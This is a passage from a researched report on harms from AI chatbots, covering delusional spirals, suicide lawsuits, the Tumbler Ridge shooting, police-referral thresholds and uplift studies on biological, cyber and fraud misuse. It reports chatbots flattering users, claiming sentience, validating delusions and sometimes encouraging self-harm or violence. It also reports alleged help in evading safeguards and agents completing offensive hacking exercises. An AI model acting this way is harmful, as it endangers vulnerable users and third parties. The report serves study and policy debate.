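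GPT-5.5 was therefore one of the safest assistants when the user was plainly in crisis, but one of the weakest when it had to infer the danger from scattered clues. A company could truthfully report the first result and still respond inadequately to many distressed users. Even a conversation of 20 or so turns is short. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that risk develops over days or weeks and rarely has a single tipping point, so evaluators should follow the whole course of a person's use.

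### Inside delusional conversations

Tests with simulated users can show how an assistant behaves, but they cannot show a person becoming deluded. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied real conversations from 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. One participant died by suicide. Many of the logs came through a support group, and some participants had already told their stories to journalists. The logs held 391,562 messages, mostly exchanged with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that preceded GPT-5.

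The researchers defined 28 codes for user and chatbot behaviors in messages, and had a language model apply them to the logs. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. About half of the participants developed pseudoscientific theories about topics such as faster-than-light travel, and about half discussed whether the AI was sentient.

The chatbots encouraged much of this. They attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages, and claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2%. In 36.3%, they summarised what the user had said to show that they understood, as many good listeners do. In one part of their paper, Moore and colleagues say that more than 70% of chatbot messages were sycophantic in some way; in another, they say more than 80%.

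Affection was also common. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it in the next three messages and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. Romance may keep people talking, or people who are already deeply involved may be more likely to talk about romance.

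The researchers hand-checked every message the software had labelled suicidal or violent, and confirmed 69 suicidal and 82 violent ones. After suicidal messages, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. After violent messages, it discouraged violence in only 16.7% of cases. The paper gives two figures for how often it encouraged violence, 17% and 33.3%, so the rate is uncertain.

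These rates come from people who reported harm, and the researchers left out logs with no sign of delusion, so the study can't show how often spirals happen. It also had no comparison group. If chatbots attribute grand significance just as often to users who stay well, that behaviour alone cannot explain the delusions. The software's labels were imperfect too, matching those of human reviewers on 77.9% of a sample of 560 messages. The reviewers rejected the label for 51 of the 133 messages it had marked as violent.

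A larger collection gives less detail about each case but shows some of the same patterns. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 real-world reports, most of them about ChatGPT. Companionship was the most common reason for using the chatbot, and many of the users were isolated. Grandiose delusions appeared 1.7 times as often as paranoid ones, as one might expect from a chatbot that flatters people. The chatbot had validated the delusion in almost half of the cases. However, the reports were short and written after the event, and reviewers agreed only moderately on which ones described a delusion.

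### Experiments on agreement and heavy use

A randomised trial can show what would have happened if the assistant had been less agreeable, which chat logs can't. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic assistant, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Those with an assistant discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks.

By the end, people with the sycophantic assistant were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to close friends and family. They also felt almost as well understood by the assistant as by the people in their lives. The gap was 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.56 for people with the neutral assistant. People with the sycophantic assistant were also slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, at 5.51 out of 7 against 5.70.

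These effects are small, and several feared effects did not appear. People with the sycophantic assistant spent as much time with others as people with the neutral one, and they were no less intellectually humble. The trial didn't measure delusions, and it ran for only three weeks, with the chat history wiped after each conversation. Those conditions are very different from talking to the same assistant for hours every night with its memory switched on. The trial supports the narrower conclusion that an agreeable assistant can make other people seem less satisfying by comparison.

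The evidence on heavy use is harder to interpret. Peart and colleagues cite a four-week study of 981 people by Fang and colleagues, in which those who used an assistant more each day reported more loneliness and less socialising. The researchers randomly assigned people to different kinds of assistant and conversation, but participants largely chose how long to spend, so heavy use may have made them lonelier, or lonely people may have used the assistant more. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, which covers 119 articles, reports that dependent use of chatbots correlates with mental health symptoms, but this correlation also doesn't show which causes the other.

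### The death of Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. In August his parents sued OpenAI for wrongful death. They allege that he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and gradually began confiding in it about his suicidal thoughts. According to their complaint, ChatGPT validated those thoughts, discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him information about methods. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm, but the conversations continued.

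OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In a November 2025 court filing, it said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had experienced suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT and had broken the company's terms of use, including the rule against bypassing safeguards.

Parts of both accounts could be true. An assistant that recommends help 100 times can still give dangerous replies elsewhere in a months-long conversation. The logs that Moore and colleagues studied contain both kinds of response to suicidal messages. Peart and colleagues note that OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. That makes the family's account plausible in general terms, but it doesn't establish what caused this death.

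### OpenAI's estimates and its reported improvements

Two months after the Raines sued, OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It estimates that in a given week, 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users belong to more than one group.

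ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in July 2025, so 0.07% would be about 490,000 people and 0.15% just over a million. If the same shares applied to the 1.2 billion users of September 2026, they would be 840,000 and 1.8 million people. These figures include anyone who shows signs of distress, whatever the cause, so they do not measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed.

These figures are uncertain even as counts of distress, because software has trouble detecting rare events. Suppose 500 in every million users are in crisis. A detector that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else would flag 400 people correctly and about 500 by mistake, so the estimated rate would be 0.09% instead of 0.05%. OpenAI warns that its figures may change substantially as its methods improve. Such software can also miss people who never make their distress obvious, like the student with the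 coursework.

In the same publication, OpenAI reported large improvements after it retrained GPT-5 with help from more than 170 clinicians. On a set of difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, the share of replies that met the company's standards rose from 27% to 92%. For suicide and self-harm it rose from 77% to 91%, and for emotional reliance from 50% to 97%. OpenAI estimated that replies falling short of its standards had become 65% to 80% less common in actual use. It did not give the starting rate, so a 65% reduction could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%.

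OpenAI wrote the standards, selected the conversations, trained the model and built the automated grader. The results may still be accurate, but a model can improve by its developer's definition of a good reply without improving as much by anyone else's. The clinicians' ratings showed a smaller improvement, with 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o.

The clinicians also agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. If about half of the replies were undesirable, two people guessing at random would agree on about 50%. The clinicians did better than chance, but they still disagreed on 23% to 29% of replies. A score of 92% therefore means 92% compliance with one version of good practice.

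Outside researchers have been more critical. A March 2026 study in *JAMA Psychiatry*, summarised in Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT unwittingly reinforces users' psychotic ideations*, found that every version of ChatGPT it tested gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies to psychotic prompts at a rate that would be unacceptable in a clinic. GPT-5.5, which met the support workers' standard in 59% of conversations when the signs appeared together and 3% when they were spread out, came out after OpenAI's improvements. The tests used different conversations and standards, so their scores aren't directly comparable. OpenAI estimated that its models stayed more than 95% reliable in long conversations, but its tests of these included explicit requests for instructions on self-harm or suicide.

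### Cause, aggravation or coincidence

A chatbot could be involved in a person's psychosis in at least three ways. It could cause an illness that would not otherwise have developed, or worsen one that was already present or developing. It could also play no causal role, if someone who is becoming ill happens to use a chatbot a great deal. In UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, the psychiatrist Karthik Sarma calls this a "chicken and egg" problem. For the same reason, the review *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) prefers the term "AI-associated psychosis" to the popular "AI psychosis".

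Some cases must be coincidences. Suppose, for illustration, that two people in every 10,000 develop psychosis in a given year whether or not they use a chatbot. Among 700 million users, that would be 140,000 people, and many of them would talk to ChatGPT about what was happening to them. Delusions have also long drawn on new technology. Moore and colleagues mention a 1919 account of patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them. Unlike that machine, a chatbot can reply, and the logs contain many examples of chatbots agreeing with delusions and adding to them.

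Psychiatric records provide some evidence that chatbots make existing illness worse. Researchers in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". Aarhus University's *New research* reports that they found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have had harmful consequences, most often involving delusions, suicidal thoughts or eating disorders. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, believes there are many more cases, because the search could find only those where staff had learned of the chatbot use and written it down.

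He may be right, but the search can't show how common the problem is. Clinicians might also have recorded chatbot use because it was striking, even when it made little difference to the illness. The researchers stress that they did not demonstrate cause and effect. Østergaard nevertheless considers the evidence strong enough to advise caution for people with severe conditions such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. His advice seems sensible because it has little downside and doesn't depend on chatbots being the original cause.

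Individual cases can show how several factors interact. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose psychosis was primarily caused by drugs. The chatbot supported the patient's delusions, and the clinicians considered it one of several influences on the patient's behaviour, engagement with treatment and decline.

Many clinicians have seen something similar. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (2026) summarises a New York Times report in which more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists described their experiences with patients who used chatbots. Their accounts were overwhelmingly negative, but clinicians mostly see people who are already unwell, and clinicians with a worrying case may have been more eager to talk to a reporter.

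There is less evidence that chatbots cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well. In the collection of 185 reports, harm most often began between April and September 2025. Cases would cluster like this if a particular model or update were responsible. But the press also began to cover the subject widely in those months, which may have led more people to recognise and report what had happened to them. Comparing new cases before and after several model updates would help separate the two explanations. Researchers could not ethically assign vulnerable people to a chatbot that endorses their delusions, so they will probably have to rely on studies that follow users over time.

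Of the three possibilities, the evidence best supports worsening. The psychiatric records and the case report describe it, and chatbots tend to validate what users believe, which is a plausible mechanism.

### Reported benefits and harms

Many people say that assistants help them. Peart and colleagues report a poll of 2,000 UK adults, commissioned by the charity Mental Health UK in late 2025, which found that 37% had used a chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing. Two thirds of these users had used a general-purpose assistant instead of a dedicated mental health app.

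Among the users, 66% found chatbots beneficial and 20% (roughly 150 people) said a chatbot had helped them avoid a potential mental health crisis. But 11% (roughly 80) said they had received harmful information about suicide, and 9% (roughly 65) said a chatbot had triggered thoughts of self-harm or suicide. The same person could be in more than one group.

Subtracting the harms from the benefits would not show a net gain. People can't know for certain that they would have had a crisis without the chatbot, or that the chatbot triggered their thoughts. Anyone who had died or was too ill to answer could not take part. Feeling better is also an imperfect measure of benefit. In the three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues found that people felt better after talking to the sycophantic assistant, but found none of the wider benefits that support from other people usually brings.

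It also matters what other support people can get. About a quarter of the chatbot users in the UK poll gave long waits for support as a reason for using one. Peart and colleagues cite a British Medical Association estimate that 1.7 million people were on England's waiting lists for mental health care in 2025. In a separate survey about community mental health services, 42% of people said their condition got worse while they waited. For someone on a waiting list, the realistic alternative to an assistant may be several months without any support.

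Stronger evidence of benefit comes from chatbots built for treatment. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial of one such chatbot for adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders. Users' symptoms fell significantly more than those of people on a waiting list. But the trial is weak evidence about ChatGPT or Claude, which developers did not design as treatments. Some of the Danish patients also used general-purpose chatbots in ways that may have helped them, for example to understand their symptoms or to feel less lonely. Østergaard wants researchers to test such uses in controlled trials, as rigorously as they would any other treatment.

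## When a developer detects danger and must decide whom to tell

A person may carry out an attack even after an assistant refuses to help plan it. If the developer has noticed the conversation, it knows something the intended victims do not, and it must decide whether to close the account, call the police, tell the person's family or do nothing more.

### From an automated flag to a call to the police

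OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles possible violence. Software, including classifiers and models that reason about a conversation, checks users' messages and behavior for warning signs. When it flags something, trained reviewers examine the exchange, the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. They can dismiss the flag, find that the user broke the usage policy, or send the case for closer review.

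OpenAI closes a user's account after a serious violation. It may also close their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones, though they can appeal. In a small number of cases, staff investigate further and assess the risk against set criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

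Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 for violations of every kind, including use from unsupported regions. It received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, about one for every nine appeals. The error rate for all bans could be quite different, because most banned users never appealed and those with a good case were probably more likely to appeal.

Developers can also tell someone close to the user. OpenAI alerts parents with linked accounts to possible signs of acute distress. Since July 2026 it has also alerted them when it deactivates their teenager's account over violence (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). In April it announced that adult users would be able to choose a trusted contact, whom it could notify if they seemed to need support. A mistaken message to a parent usually does less damage than a mistaken police visit. But relatives aren't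 always the right people to tell, since the user may be threatening someone they live with.

### The threshold for calling the police

In 2025 OpenAI's standard for a referral was an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" (quoted by the law professor Geist, 2026, in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*). Someone who owns a gun and writes that he will shoot a named colleague tomorrow would probably meet it. Someone who has spent months describing shootings without mentioning a place or date might be just as dangerous but not meet it, because nothing suggests that an attack is imminent.

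OpenAI has since loosened how it applies this standard. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government in a February letter that staff could now refer users who had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. She wrote that the company had worked on the new criteria "several months ago". OpenAI did not answer when Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect. Its April statement still uses the words "imminent and credible", so outsiders can't tell from the wording how much has changed in practice.

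Anthropic's published standard limits the release of user information but makes an exception when Anthropic believes an emergency may result in imminent physical harm or death. OpenAI's policy on government data requests (2026) has a similar exception for a danger of death or serious physical injury. Both exceptions allow the companies to share information in an emergency but do not commit them to reporting every user who seems dangerous.

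### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account for activity related to gun violence. The account belonged to Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager from the small town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Reviewers considered whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not contact the police because, according to O'Leary, it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". Van Rootselaar also used a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching banned users failed to detect.

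On 10 February 2026, she killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then went to her former school, where she killed an educational assistant and five students aged 12 and 13 before taking her own life. The attack injured another 27 people. OpenAI discovered the second account after her name became public and passed it to the police.

Canadian ministers called OpenAI to a meeting later that month. In the letter that followed, O'Leary promised to:

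- keep strengthening the referral criteria with the Canadian government and outside experts;
- set up direct contacts with Canadian police;
- direct users in distress to help in their own area;
- get better at detecting banned users who return, and periodically review the thresholds at which software flags possible violence.

O'Leary also wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would refer the June account if it discovered it today. OpenAI already knew about the shooting when it made that claim, so the claim is weak evidence that the criteria work. A better test would be to apply the criteria to other old cases and count how many people they pick out and how many of those were dangerous. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, announced that OpenAI would re-examine previously flagged cases in this way, but BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that the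 company did not specifically confirm this.

In October, OpenAI announced further changes. ChatGPT will give all users less detail about past mass attacks, and will be able to end a conversation if someone seems fixated on violence. If that happens several times, OpenAI may pause the account.

### What the lawsuits allege

Victims and their families filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in California in April 2026. Thirty more plaintiffs joined them in September, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia filed its own suit on 21 September, naming both the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. It wants compensation for costs such as a replacement school, and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. Weichel (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI over deadly Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*,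 quotes the province's central claim: "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy." (The RCMP is Canada's national police force.)

OpenAI accepts that it banned the account and did not tell the police. In April, Altman apologised to the town for not reporting it. Jung (2026), in *AI & LAW*, a column by a South Korean lawyer, notes that an apology is not an admission of legal liability and that the main issues remain unproven.

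| Question | What the plaintiffs allege | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| How serious was the activity in June 2025? | OpenAI knew that she was planning an attack | Reviewers saw grounds for a ban, but no credible and imminent planning |
| Who decided not to call the police? | Safety staff recommended a referral, and Altman and other leaders overruled them | It denies that particular executives were involved |
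| How did ChatGPT respond to her? | It engaged with her violent fantasies and helped her evade safeguards | It turned down over 1,800 of her prompts and suggested professional help on over 500 occasions |
| Should OpenAI have called? | A call could have prevented the attack | It had no legal duty to warn the police |

The second question matters most for judging OpenAI's process. If staff recommended a referral, the software and the reviewers had identified the danger, and the failure came at the final decision. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, attributes the allegation that staff did so to OpenAI whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports a more specific allegation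 from a December filing, that the company rejected two recommendations to contact Canadian police.

The figures on refusals come from OpenAI's December request to dismiss the lawsuits, which Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) covers. OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively, but its own figures are hard to interpret without those conversations. As in Adam Raine's case, a high count of safe replies doesn't rule out dangerous ones. If many of the refused requests concerned violence, they were also repeated warning signs from one person.

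Outsiders may soon be able to check the shooter's ChatGPT records. In early December, a federal judge ordered their release with most redactions removed, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). Within days, a new filing described the conversations, including claims about violent fantasies and evading safeguards, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit details ChatGPT conversations before Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). OpenAI had earlier refused to give the records to British Columbia. It is also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents, as The Canadian Press (2026) reports in *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*.

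It's impossible to tell from the conversations whether a call to the police would have prevented the attack. The police would have had eight months to act. They might have found weapons or brought in mental health services, or they might have visited once, found nothing and left. In October, US authorities charged a man from Washington State with conspiring with Van Rootselaar to plan the shooting. If the charge is true, there may have been evidence of a plan outside ChatGPT, but it would have helped only if it already existed when the police investigated.

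### Why most alarms are false

A company that reports too few users may miss an attacker, but reporting every flagged user would send the police to many harmless people. The choice is difficult because very few users are planning violence, and rarity also complicates OpenAI's estimates of distress.

A detector that sounds accurate can still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose an assistant has 10 million users, 100 of whom are planning violence, and a detector catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It flags 90 planners and about 10,000 other people, so more than 99% of the people it flags are not planning violence.

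Now suppose that human reviewers read every flagged conversation, and that they recognise 80% of the real planners and clear 99% of the harmless users. They would report 72 planners and 100 harmless people to the police, so about 42% of the reports would be correct. But they would also dismiss 18 planners whom the software had caught, and they would read the private conversations of about 10,000 harmless people. At 15 minutes per conversation, the work would take about 2,500 hours.

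The company could instead raise the detector's threshold, so that it flags only stronger signs of danger. Suppose it now catches 60% of planners and wrongly flags 0.01% of everyone else. The table compares the results, assuming the reviewers are equally accurate in both cases.

| Method | Planners identified | Harmless people identified | Share correct | Planners missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% | 10 |
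| Detector and human review | 72 | 100 | 42% | 28 |
| Stricter detector alone | 60 | 1,000 | 5.7% | 40 |
| Stricter detector and human review | 48 | 10 | 83% | 52 |

With the stricter detector and human review, most reports are correct, but more than half of the planners go unreported. The 83% figure is probably optimistic, because the harmless people whom a stricter detector still flags, such as a novelist writing in a killer's voice, are likely to be the hardest for reviewers to clear.

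OpenAI acknowledges the same trade-off in its work on detecting mental health crises, because catching a useful share of dangerous conversations means accepting some false alarms. That is a good reason not to send every automated flag to the police, but it is a weaker defence of the Tumbler Ridge decision, because people had already reviewed that account. OpenAI has not published the figure that mattered by then, which is how often accounts that looked like hers to a reviewer belonged to someone dangerous.

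### What the referral count shows

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not report how many referrals led to arrests or charges, or which countries received them.

The number is small for a service with 1.2 billion weekly users. Scaled up to that many people, the example with the first detector and human review would produce more than 20,000 reports, about 100 times as many as OpenAI made in the quarter. The count alone can't show whether people who reveal violent plans to ChatGPT are much rarer than one in 100,000, or whether OpenAI uses a much stricter threshold or misses more of them.

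OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 28 emergency requests from governments for user data in the first half of 2026, but it gives no count of the company's own warnings about violence. Anthropic's public figures don't include such a count either. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but Rijo notes that the company has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of accounts it bans. The most useful figure would be the share of referrals in which the police found a real danger.

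### The case for a duty to warn

The main argument for a legal duty draws on the rules for therapists. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court considered the case of a patient who told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman and later killed her. The court held that a therapist who learns that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person, even if that means disclosing some confidential information.

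A developer can be in a similar position when it learns privately of a danger that the people at risk have no other way of discovering. Once an employee has read a threatening conversation, much of the intrusion on the user's privacy has already happened, so the remaining question is whether to act on the threat.

Developers already report child abuse material on a large scale. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic made 15,079 reports to the US clearing house for this material, and OpenAI made 126,597. However, 12,614 of Anthropic's reports came from software that matches uploads against known illegal images. No equivalent exists for violent plans, which a reviewer has to infer from someone's words.

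OpenAI argues that it doesn't have the "special duty to warn" of a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens a readily identifiable person. The comparison is imperfect because a therapist usually knows the patient's name and history and can ask follow-up questions, while a reviewer may have only a few pages of text from a stranger. In an Al Jazeera article carried by the Dominican Republic Post (*The chatbot murder guide*, 2026), Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, said that current models can't reliably tell whether a conversation is hypothetical or likely to lead to harm. But reviewers are least certain in vague cases, and a duty to warn could be limited to clear ones.

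There is little evidence that warnings prevent violence. OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and links to two news reports as support. One concerns a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers, and the other a cyberstalking case in Florida. A referral may have prevented a killing in the Brazilian case, but the man's lawyer denies that he is guilty. *Tarasoff* itself shows that alerting the police may not be enough. The psychologist called the campus police, who briefly detained the patient and let him go, but nobody warned the woman.

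Jung points out that a company that screens conversations may face more liability than one that does not, because it can be treated as having control over the risk. If the law required companies to report only the danger they find, some might screen less. The law could avoid this by requiring monitoring as well, but that would raise a larger privacy problem.

### The case against

Jenin Younes, a US civil liberties lawyer, told Al Jazeera that forcing companies to build a surveillance system would probably go too far for her, though she takes seriously the risk that AI could help people carry out mass killings. OpenAI and Anthropic already monitor conversations, so for their users a duty to report threats would mostly mean that staff read and report more conversations. The change would be bigger at companies that don't yet screen for threats. In the worked example, human reviewers read the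 conversations of about 140 harmless people for every planner they report.

There are some real cases of wrongful police contact. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a user to San Francisco police over messages that appeared to threaten its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The man had claimed to own a rifle. He later told a newspaper that he was joking, and police neither detained nor charged him. Reporting him may still have been reasonable given what Anthropic knew, since a joke can be worded the same way as a threat.

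The consequences were much heavier in Brazil, where the farmer spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic tag and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the missing replies could help his case if they showed that ChatGPT had proposed a crime story just before he wrote a violent message, or hurt it if they showed that ChatGPT had urged him to stop.

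The third objection is that people in trouble will stop speaking openly if they fear a police visit. A man frightened by his own violent thoughts might not mention them to a chatbot, and so never see a suggestion to get help. Many people use chatbots for mental health support, so many could be affected, but the number of users doesn't show how many would go quiet. Researchers could check whether users mention violent thoughts less often after news of police referrals. Some users might also move to models that run on their own computers, where no developer can see the conversation.

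Geist favours more transparency over more police reporting. The Canadian legal clinic CIPPIC argues that restricting access to chatbots would not settle what companies must do once they detect alarming behaviour. The clinic also describes talks between OpenAI and the Canadian government about having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations. Using outside experts would take the final decision away from a company that has its own reputation and legal costs to consider, but more people would read private conversations.

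A narrower duty could apply only when a company's own reviewers conclude that someone is seriously dangerous. This would avoid most of the false alarms in the worked example. Whether it would have applied at Tumbler Ridge depends on what OpenAI's staff recommended in June 2025, which is disputed.

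## Users and outsiders who turn assistants against other people

Most people who misuse an assistant against someone else give less warning than the Tumbler Ridge shooter did. They ask for a polite letter, computer code or an edited photo, and the victim is often a stranger who has never used the assistant. How much the assistant contributed depends partly on what the user could have done without it.

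### How researchers measure uplift

Researchers call this contribution "uplift," meaning how much more a person can do with an assistant than with the means they already have. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that the word also covers beneficial gains, although safety researchers mostly use it when asking whether AI creates or increases a risk.

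In a typical experiment, researchers randomly assign people to two groups and give both the same task. One group can use an assistant and the internet, and the other only the internet. If 30% of the first group succeed and 20% of the second, the uplift is 10 percentage points, or a factor of 1.5. Researchers can't get this figure by testing the model alone, because a beginner may not know what to ask or may be unable to carry out correct instructions.

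Keeping AI away from the comparison group is hard. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, notes that search engines increasingly include AI and that participants can open a commercial assistant at home after the session. Using AI in either way would make the uplift look smaller than it is.

The way researchers express a result also affects how large it sounds. The AI Security Institute (AISI) asked people without scientific training to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Those who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one, compared with a group using only the internet. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this does not mean they were 4.7 times as likely to succeed. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, the same result would mean that about 34% of the model group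 did, and if 50% had succeeded, about 82%.

### Biological weapons: written answers and laboratory work

The largest gains have come from written tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave hard biology problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments. Participants had up to 13 hours for some problems. Those with access to several leading models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Experts working without AI had scores on four of the eight problem sets, and the novices with models beat them on three of those four.

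The blog post *Novice Uplift?* objects that accuracy rose only from about 5% to 17%, so the novices still got most answers wrong. But the models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so uplift could grow as people get better at using assistants, even if the models stay the same. The developers' safeguards seem to have made little difference, since 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they wanted.

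Laboratory work is a harder test because it also requires manual skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 153 people, most of them undergraduates with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attempted tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but received only safety training. Half could use models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off.

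Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The median forecast had been 27% with models and 12% without, according to *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

The two groups had only nine successes between them, so the results are compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or raising it to 2.6 times what it would have been. People with models tended to get further before they failed, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

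The trial also gives some reasons why the models didn't help more. They often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A beginner may learn more from watching someone handle equipment than from reading a correct description of it.

Studies of attack planning have produced mixed results too. An early trial by the research organisation RAND compared 15 teams and found no significant difference between the plans of those with 2023 models and those with only the internet. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger Amazon study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Non-experts wrote plans, and specialists graded them without knowing who had used a model. Amazon confirmed a material uplift only for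 radiological weapons, although the specialists sometimes rated the instructions in plans written with the model as expert-level. Amazon tested the model before release and used the results to decide on safeguards, so the results don't show what its customers can obtain.

On this evidence, assistants from 2025 helped beginners answer questions and write protocols much more than they helped them finish laboratory work. That is somewhat reassuring about biological weapons, which require both, but it is less relevant to crimes that people commit entirely on a computer.

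### Computer attacks: from advice to agents

AISI commissioned RAND to run a similar trial for computer attacks. In that trial, described in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), 157 people tried to break into practice targets between September 2025 and January 2026, half of them with AI tools. Almost nobody completed the harder exercises, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical skills, but most of the trial's results were not statistically significant.

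Refusals slowed some participants down. Half of the people with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times.

A few months later, RAND gave the same exercises to Claude Code, an Anthropic program that can run commands on a computer as well as suggest them. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that it solved each exercise in less than an hour, and all of them for under $20 in total. The researchers gave it simple instructions that required no knowledge of computer security and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

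The first trial's result may well have been accurate for the chatbots of 2025, but it was out of date by the time RAND published it in May 2026. A novice has to understand and carry out each piece of a chatbot's advice, but mostly just has to install an agent and state a goal. However, the practice targets had no defenders watching for an intruder, so the same agent might do worse against a well-run company.

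Progress of this kind is a general problem for uplift studies. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, the Institute had estimated a doubling time of eight months, and two later models exceeded both trends. At 4.7 months per doubling, tasks become almost six times as long in a year, and it can take about a year to recruit participants, run a trial and publish the results.

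### Fraud and impersonation

Fraud takes little technical skill, and much of the work is writing, which assistants do well. In a 2024 experiment, Fred Heiding and colleagues sent 101 volunteers phishing emails, which try to trick people into clicking a harmful link. Among people sent an ordinary mass-produced email, 12% clicked. The rate was 54% for emails that human experts had tailored to each recipient, and the same for emails that an AI system had researched and written by itself. When a person corrected the AI's work, the rate was 56%.

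The AI's emails were no more persuasive than the experts' emails, but the software needs far less time for each target. A criminal who once had time to research 20 people might now research thousands. The percentages are imprecise because the researchers split 101 people into four groups. Also, someone who clicks on a link doesn't necessarily lose money.

Police figures count actual losses but are much vaguer about AI's role. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers about a million complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center. Of these, 22,364 (2.2%) mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million (4.3% of the total). People aged 60 and over made 14% of the AI-related complaints but lost 39% of the money.

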